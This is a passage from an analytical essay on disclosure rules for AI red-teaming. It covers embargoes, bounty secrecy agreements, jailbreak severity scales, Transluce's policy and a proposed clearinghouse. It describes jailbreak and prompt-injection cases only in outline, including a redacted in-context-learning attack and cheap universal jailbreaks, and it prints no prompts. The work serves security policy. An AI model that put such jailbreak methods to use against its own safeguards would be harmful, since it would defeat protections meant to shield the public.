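Some harmful cases are missing too. A criminal who copies a jailbreak from a paper will not explain where he got it, and a company that catches him may say nothing. These omissions make publication look safer than it is, and nobody knows whether they outweigh the opposite bias, which comes from harmless disclosures that were never written up.

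To solve this, researchers would have to choose disclosures before knowing how they turned out, rather than collect more famous incidents. For example, they could take every jailbreak and prompt injection published in one month and follow each for a year. They could check when developers blocked the method, search forums and web pages for copies, and test whether later versions worked better against the same defences. Developers would have to search their logs for the same methods, including logs from the months before publication, because an attack already in use would otherwise look like a result of the paper.

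## Disclosure rules in AI red-teaming

Researchers who find an attack must decide whom to tell before anyone can know how others would use it. Software security has an established practice for this, coordinated disclosure, and the main proposals for AI borrow from it. Coordinated disclosure assumes that each flaw has an owner who can fix it, which is only partly true of a language model.

### How the routine works in software

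Suppose a student finds a flaw in a free code library for reading image files, which three camera makers and a photo website use. She could write to all four, but she may not know who they are, and some may have nobody who reads such reports. She can instead go to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has brokered disclosures since 1988.

CERT/CC's staff check the report, identify the companies whose products contain the flaw and tell them privately. Everyone then tries to agree on an embargo. During the embargo, the library's maintainers write a patch and the companies build it into their products. When it ends, the companies release their updates and CERT/CC publishes an advisory that describes the flaw. Attackers who read the advisory may reach some users before they install the update.

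According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, embargoes traditionally lasted a few months, and the finder could still warn other affected parties in private. Companies had time to prepare before researchers could speak publicly, but no single company could suppress a finding indefinitely. The end date also puts pressure on companies, since the software studies found that disclosure makes vendors patch faster.

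### Where language models strain it

An embargo on a software vulnerability can end when the patch is ready, but a jailbreak usually gets only a mitigation. A company that wants to delay publication can therefore always say it is still working on the problem, and a researcher who wants to publish can reply that the reported prompt no longer works. A fixed deadline settles the dispute, but it will sometimes mean publishing an attack whose variants still work.

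One attack can also affect many companies. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 channels for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Researchers had asked the team where to report flaws that affected several developers. They often needed to report to several places, each with its own form. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd has 7 fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. The team found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so a company with the same weakness may not learn of it unless the finder also fills in that company's form. CERT/CC could pass the report on, but few of the AI researchers the team spoke to knew about it.

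A report also has to specify what the recipient should repair. Claude, for instance, comes in several models and versions, and people use it through Anthropic's website, their own code or other firms' products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need these details, but most forms have space only for the model's name. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that testers similarly concentrate on the model and neglect the system around it, and that the field has not agreed on the scope of red-teaming or how to judge its results. If a shop's AI assistant reveals one customer's address to another, the fault may lie in the model or in the shop's decision to let the assistant read every order, and the model's developer can repair only the model.

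Researchers may break a developer's usage policy just by testing for jailbreaks, because these policies forbid people to seek harmful outputs. Software companies often deal with this problem through safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that this promise may not cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude them from the programmes that offer it. A researcher who reports a jailbreak may then be admitting to a breach of contract.

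A company's promise cannot protect researchers when the evidence itself is illegal. In some places, possessing an image of child sexual abuse is a crime even if an AI made it and the holder only wants to report it. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting forms give guidance on this.

### What attack papers leave out

Researchers who publish an attack in a paper decide for themselves what to withhold and whom to warn. The choices were nearly opposite in two papers from 2026.

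The long-conversation study from the first section tested three commercial models in 15 conversations and produced four jailbreaks. The paper and its code omit the successful prompts and the descriptions of two of the harmful goals tested, but other researchers can request the full material. No company was warned, since the framings were already public.

Withholding the prompts from the public makes the attacks harder to copy, but withholding them from developers too loses most of the defensive benefit. The Rapid Response experiment showed that a developer can train a filter on the exact wording of a successful attack. A developer can do much less knowing only that academic framings sometimes work. Sending developers the prompts privately would have added almost no risk.

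The other team attacked GPT-5.4 through in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. They gave OpenAI their full method and results before publishing. The paper includes their prompt templates, with the harmful content removed, and shortened versions of the model's answers. They argued that concealing the attack would achieve little because anyone with ordinary access to the model could carry it out. The attack succeeded in 48 of 200 attempts on a standard set of harmful requests, and it never worked on six of the ten OpenAI models they tried.

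Their redactions remove dangerous instructions but reveal the structure of the attack, which was the new part. The paper also reports which design choices make the attack succeed more often. Timm and colleagues withheld similar information from their public report. The paper's disclosure statement omits how long OpenAI had to respond and whether it fixed anything, and it mentions no other company. The researchers had tested only OpenAI's models, so any other developer whose models had the same weakness would have learned of the attack when the paper was published.

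Whom to warn and what to publish are independent decisions. A team could warn every developer likely to be affected, publish the success rates and the general weakness, and withhold the templates. This would combine the better half of each paper's approach, but it would lose some scientific value because other researchers could not check the result without asking for the templates.

Two papers are too few to show whether researchers typically warn anyone before publishing an attack. Longpre and colleagues surveyed reporting channels rather than papers, and say only that many jailbreaks end up on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. Happe and Cito counted how many developers of AI hacking systems released their code, but that count doesn't show how many warned anyone first.

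The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* has experts review its material before release because writing about AI and cyberattacks can help attackers. But the Forum's members are the companies whose models researchers attack, so independent researchers might not want those companies deciding what they can publish.

### Where a jailbreak report can go

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed what the main developers offered in August 2026. Their account of the terms is as follows.

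| Developer and type of jailbreak | Where a finder can report it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, weapons | Bounty programme | Acceptance needed; a non-disclosure agreement covers prompts, outputs, findings and communications |
| Anthropic, weapons | Bounty programme | Acceptance needed; no disclosure without consent, even after a repair |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks with Fable 5 | Open programme, unpaid | No secrecy agreement; the finder agrees the timing of publication and may tell other developers |
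| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | Outside the vulnerability programme; no guaranteed response |
| Meta | No dedicated channel | Outside the vulnerability programme |
| SpaceXAI | A general safety email address | Outside the bounty programme |

"Weapons" here means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic confirms the open programme for cyber jailbreaks, which it runs on the bounty platform HackerOne.

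The exclusions are more complicated than the table shows. Longpre and colleagues report that Google divides attacks made through prompts into four categories and accepts three in its vulnerability programme. It sends violations of its content rules elsewhere. A prompt injection that steals a user's email would therefore probably qualify, while a jailbreak that gets Gemini to describe a weapon would not.

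Google's reason for this is that such weaknesses need long-term work. Even if that is right, the company would want to know about a new universal jailbreak, but its product offers no good way to describe one. Users can mark a single answer as unsafe, but the button doesn't cover the method that produced it. On the legal form, users explain why the content was unlawful in their country.

The only recorded report to SpaceXAI's email address received just an automated reply. Barton-Cooper sent it in October 2025, with a universal jailbreak and redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The company may have acted on the report without telling him, but he had no way to know whether to keep waiting.

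Nine of the 12 channels that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allow public disclosure, including forms run by OpenAI and Anthropic. The survey appears to cover the companies' general security forms rather than their weapons bounties, which would explain why its results differ from the secrecy terms in the table. A company may let someone publish an ordinary software flaw but not a jailbreak. Only 3 of the 12 channels accept anonymous reports, which might put off the many jailbreakers who work under pseudonyms.

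Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure, since the open one appeared after the government forced Fable 5 offline. The programmes' subject matter could also justify some of the difference. Developers can patch a software flaw that a jailbroken model reveals, but a reader who learns how to produce a toxin keeps that knowledge. This is a good reason to keep the harmful answers secret permanently, though a weaker reason to forbid researchers to say when they found a jailbreak and when the company blocked it.

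### What the secrecy agreements buy

Developers want confidentiality mainly because an attacker could use a powerful jailbreak before the company has blocked it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this reason but object that the confidentiality agreements have no end date and cover far more than the dangerous details. It is also unclear whether someone who has signed one company's agreement may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness, so the agreements work worst for jailbreaks that affect the most models.

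They also think the agreements protect companies' reputations more than the public. Developers like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, and an agreement that covers every finding keeps the failures private. The same interest could affect how companies grade reports, since most grade submissions themselves using criteria that finders can't see. Gleave says companies dispute severity and set their own repair timetables even with FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper find jailbreaks and would gain from better terms, which might affect how they interpret the companies' motives, though their description of the contracts doesn't depend on it.

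A strict agreement may also drive away the people the company wants. When OpenAI opened a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, comments on the technology forum Hacker News were largely critical. Users complained that if OpenAI rejected a finding, participants would have no recourse and still could not talk about it. One said the work matched his interests but that the agreement was "a lot to ask". Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, wonders why anybody would sign such an agreement when the company may not pay. Forum comments can't show how many capable testers stayed away, but OpenAI could find out more by asking people who abandoned an application.

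Someone who refuses the agreement and finds a weapons jailbreak can keep it to himself, look for a personal contact at the company, or post it where attackers will see it. The agreement could therefore cause some of the early publication it is meant to prevent, although nobody knows whether it prevents more than it causes.

### Grading a jailbreak

The Fable 5 dispute centred on how much a jailbreak matters. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a security problem nobody can fully solve needs a standard measure of severity, so that organisations know what to deal with first. CVSS is the software industry's system for scoring the severity of vulnerabilities. Two proposed equivalents for AI appeared in 2026, and both cover only cyberattacks.

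Anthropic's draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Graders score four things and add up the results:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
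- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models he needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily he could obtain the jailbreak in the first place.

Suppose a tester gets a well-guarded model to examine an imaginary bakery's ordering page, a request it should have refused, and the model finds a flaw. If every free scanner would have found the same flaw, the capability gain is zero. Scoring then stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, regardless of how many websites the jailbreak works on or how many people know about it.

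Now suppose the bakery's flaw is so subtle that no other available tool could have found it, and the jailbreak works only for that flaw. The tester reports it privately and later posts it online.

| What graders score | Flaw that any scanner finds | Subtle flaw, reported privately | Subtle flaw, after posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| Breadth | Not scored | 0 | 0 |
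| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Depends on the skill needed | The same |
| Discoverability | Not scored | 0 | Full marks |
| Result | CJS-0 | Sum of the first and third scores | The same sum plus full marks for discoverability |

The jailbreak is the same in the last two columns, and its severity rose only because the tester published it, so spread counts as part of the harm on this scale. Developers could estimate in advance how much publication would increase a finding's severity by scoring it once as a secret and once as a public method.

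The total is a minimum score. Graders may not lower it, but they may raise it, for instance if the developer has no mitigation in sight or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with others that remain unfixed. This limits a company's ability to play down a finding after scoring it, but a company that grades its own findings can still give them low scores initially.

Capability gain also depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw that month would have given attackers a large capability gain, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same result today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

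The Frontier Model Forum published its own framework for grading jailbreaks in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. It has four matching scores, each from 0 to 3. The capability gain score limits how high or low the overall rating can go. A jailbreak gets 3 for capability gain if it makes the model about as useful for cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. It gets 3 for scope if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

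Both scales give most weight to what an attacker could not have got elsewhere, so by Anthropic's account the Fable 5 jailbreak would probably score zero. Neither scale directly measures whether the filters held, which was the administration's concern. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the jailbreak was minor but observes that the company is trying to set rules the whole industry may have to follow. Anthropic was also a founding member of the Forum. Its stake in the rules doesn't rule out a sensible standard, but that standard shouldn't be used to settle a dispute Anthropic was in a few months earlier.

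Other organisations start from different questions. Microsoft, as Kumari reports, wants people to judge an incident by its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. Mozilla's bounty programme 0DIN measures how thoroughly a technique defeats safeguards. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula

score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.3 × R + 0.3 × F),

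where V and M are the shares of tested vendors and models that the technique beats, R is the share of subjects it can be adapted to, and F is the average fidelity of the output, a measure of its quality. In the worked example, a technique that beats 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, adapts to 2 of 3 subjects and has 80 per cent fidelity scores about 6.95 out of 10.

A jailbreak that beat every model on every subject with perfect fidelity would score 10 on this formula, but it could still be rated CJS-0 if the answers only repeated what free tools provide. The two ratings are useful for different decisions. A government worried about an attack this month should look at what the jailbreak adds. A developer deciding what to repair should also worry about the broken safeguard, because an attacker could save the jailbreak for next year's more capable model, where it might still work and would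 then unlock much more.

### Transluce's two kinds of flaw

A single embargo rule works poorly for some AI flaws. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses one procedure for security vulnerabilities and another for behavioural flaws under its August 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy*.

A security vulnerability is a reproducible problem that people widely agree is undesirable, that could soon give malicious users meaningful help, and that has a specific, feasible technical fix. This category includes ordinary software holes and the most serious failures of safeguards, including universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days if the system is already in public use. It will wait longer by mutual agreement if the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. Transluce may also warn other companies if the attack might work on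 their models.

Transluce decides case by case whether to give developers advance notice of behavioural flaws such as flattery, deception, manipulation and hate speech. If a chatbot praises every business plan, for example, an attacker gains little from learning this, but a user about to invest her savings would benefit from knowing immediately. Waiting 60 days to disclose the flaw would only leave more people with bad advice if the developer can't fix it quickly.

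Universal jailbreaks don't fit this scheme well because the definition requires a specific technical fix, and developers can usually only mitigate a jailbreak. Transluce presumably counts a good mitigation as a fix, since a strict reading would exclude some of the attacks that most need an embargo. Anthropic's scale instead lets graders raise a jailbreak's severity when no mitigation is near. The two approaches are compatible, because a flaw that nobody can fix may be especially serious even if advance notice of it may achieve less.

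Transluce's disclosure policy has important exceptions. Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially for open-weight models, which nobody can repair once they have been downloaded. It may also give no advance notice to a developer that offers no safe harbour or has a record of retaliating against researchers. This gives companies a reason to protect researchers legally, although some of the harm would fall on users of an uncooperative company's model. If Transluce has signed a non-disclosure agreement in return for special access, the agreement can override the policy, so developers' contracts can limit even an evaluator with good rules of its own.

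### Sending one report to everyone

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI so that people who find flaws don't have to fill in a dozen forms. The person reporting a flaw first answers three questions: whether it has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the program directs the person to the proper authorities and does not accept the report. Otherwise it asks for more detail, requiring 6 answers and allowing up to 30, and then produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read.

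The reporter can download the report and send it privately, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. CERT/CC is among them, so an AI flaw can enter the same coordination process as the student's image library. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to keep no copy by default, partly because a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. Each recipient still gets a copy, so adding recipients creates more places from which an attack could leak.

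FLARE-AI makes it easier to warn several companies, but it can't make them respond and doesn't set the length of the embargo. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and had security researchers try early versions on flaws they had found before. The designers then corrected the confusing terms and missing answer choices that these sessions exposed. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws or developers to repair them sooner. Longpre and colleagues list both among the questions for later research.

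### The proposal for a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to change their secrecy agreements, grading and reporting programmes immediately. Secrecy agreements would still cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but finders could describe their work in general terms once the flaw was fixed or a set period had passed. They could also tell governments and other affected developers. Companies would publish their grading criteria in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them, and finders who disagreed with a grade could appeal to such an expert. Reporting programmes would stay open all year, instead of for a month or two at a time.

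In the longer run, they propose an independent clearinghouse to do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software. Today, a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on three companies' models might join one company's bounty, sign its agreement and be unsure whether she may speak to the other two. A clearinghouse would check her identity, grade the jailbreak and notify all three companies and the relevant government bodies on the same day. It could also give the companies shared examples for training their filters. When the embargo ended, it would help her publish with credit and pay her a bounty from a developer-supported fund.

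This would probably work better than the present arrangement, but the developers' case for confidentiality is stronger than Barton-Cooper and Gleave make it sound. They treat a general description as safe to release after a repair. But if the repair blocks only the reported prompts, someone may be able to write new ones from the description, as the attacks rebuilt from papers suggest. Its safety will depend on how well the repair covers variants, so the clearinghouse would have to test this before the embargo ended.

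The three companies might also work at different speeds. If one blocks the jailbreak in two days and another takes two months, the clearinghouse has to either keep everyone quiet until the slower company finishes or publish while that company's users are still exposed. CERT/CC faces the same choice with software. A fixed deadline rightly puts pressure on the slower company, although that company's users are at risk if it misses the date.

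Notifying governments at the same time as companies could make companies reluctant to take part. A developer that fears a repeat of the Fable 5 ban may prefer a private contract with each finder over a clearinghouse that tells the government everything. A severity scale that both sides accepted beforehand would reduce that fear, and Anthropic gives this as one of its reasons for proposing a scale.

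Identity checks would help keep dangerous material away from criminals posing as researchers, but they would exclude people who find attacks and insist on staying anonymous. The clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports and require identification only from people who want payment or access to other findings. Someone who submits a jailbreak already has it, so rejecting the report would achieve little.

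Developers already have a partial alternative in the information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum arranged among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to share more through it and to publish figures on how much they use it. Such an agreement lets developers share a finding without more outsiders learning about it, but it doesn't give finders a right to publish or help companies that aren't members.

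### Copying and escalation under these rules

Most of these rules are meant to slow the spread of attacks. Embargoes delay copying, and withholding prompts makes it harder. Both work best for attacks that few people know about. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI needed only $24 to find a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks, and that some of the jailbreaks that worked in its tests used parts anyone could find on Google in about fifteen minutes. An embargo on one more technique would do little to hinder an attacker who could already find jailbreaks that cheaply or build them from public parts.

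None of the severity scales measures how much an attack would help somebody build the next one. A narrow jailbreak that barely works could score low on all of them and still show a skilled reader a new kind of weakness. Anthropic's provision for raising the grade when findings are worse in combination comes closest, but it covers only existing jailbreaks. To account for escalation, a grader would have to judge whether the idea was new and whether the fix covered the whole class of attack. These judgments would often be guesswork, but they might identify the few papers whose methods deserve a longer embargo than their current success rates suggest.

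If attackers learn mainly from publications, permanent secrecy would slow escalation more than a short embargo, because they would have less to build on. It would not stop attackers who change their methods when an attack is blocked, since a private report can lead to the same block. Secrecy also keeps other developers from preparing, so an attacker may not need a new jailbreak and can use the old one against a company that never heard about it.

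No study has tested how any of these rules affects later attacks, and most of the rules are only months old. Anthropic could begin to test this because it runs an open programme for cyber jailbreaks and a closed one for weapons. It could compare how quickly it repairs the flaws reported to each programme and how often variants later appear in its logs. The comparison would be rough because the programmes attract different people and only the closed one pays.

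Transluce's policy allows it to give a developer representative examples of an attack and hold some others back. After the developer announces a fix, Transluce can test it with the examples it kept, and anyone else could adopt the same test. If those examples still work, the developer has blocked particular prompts but not the method, and a reader of the published description could probably get through as well. If they fail, publication is safer, and attackers will need a different method.
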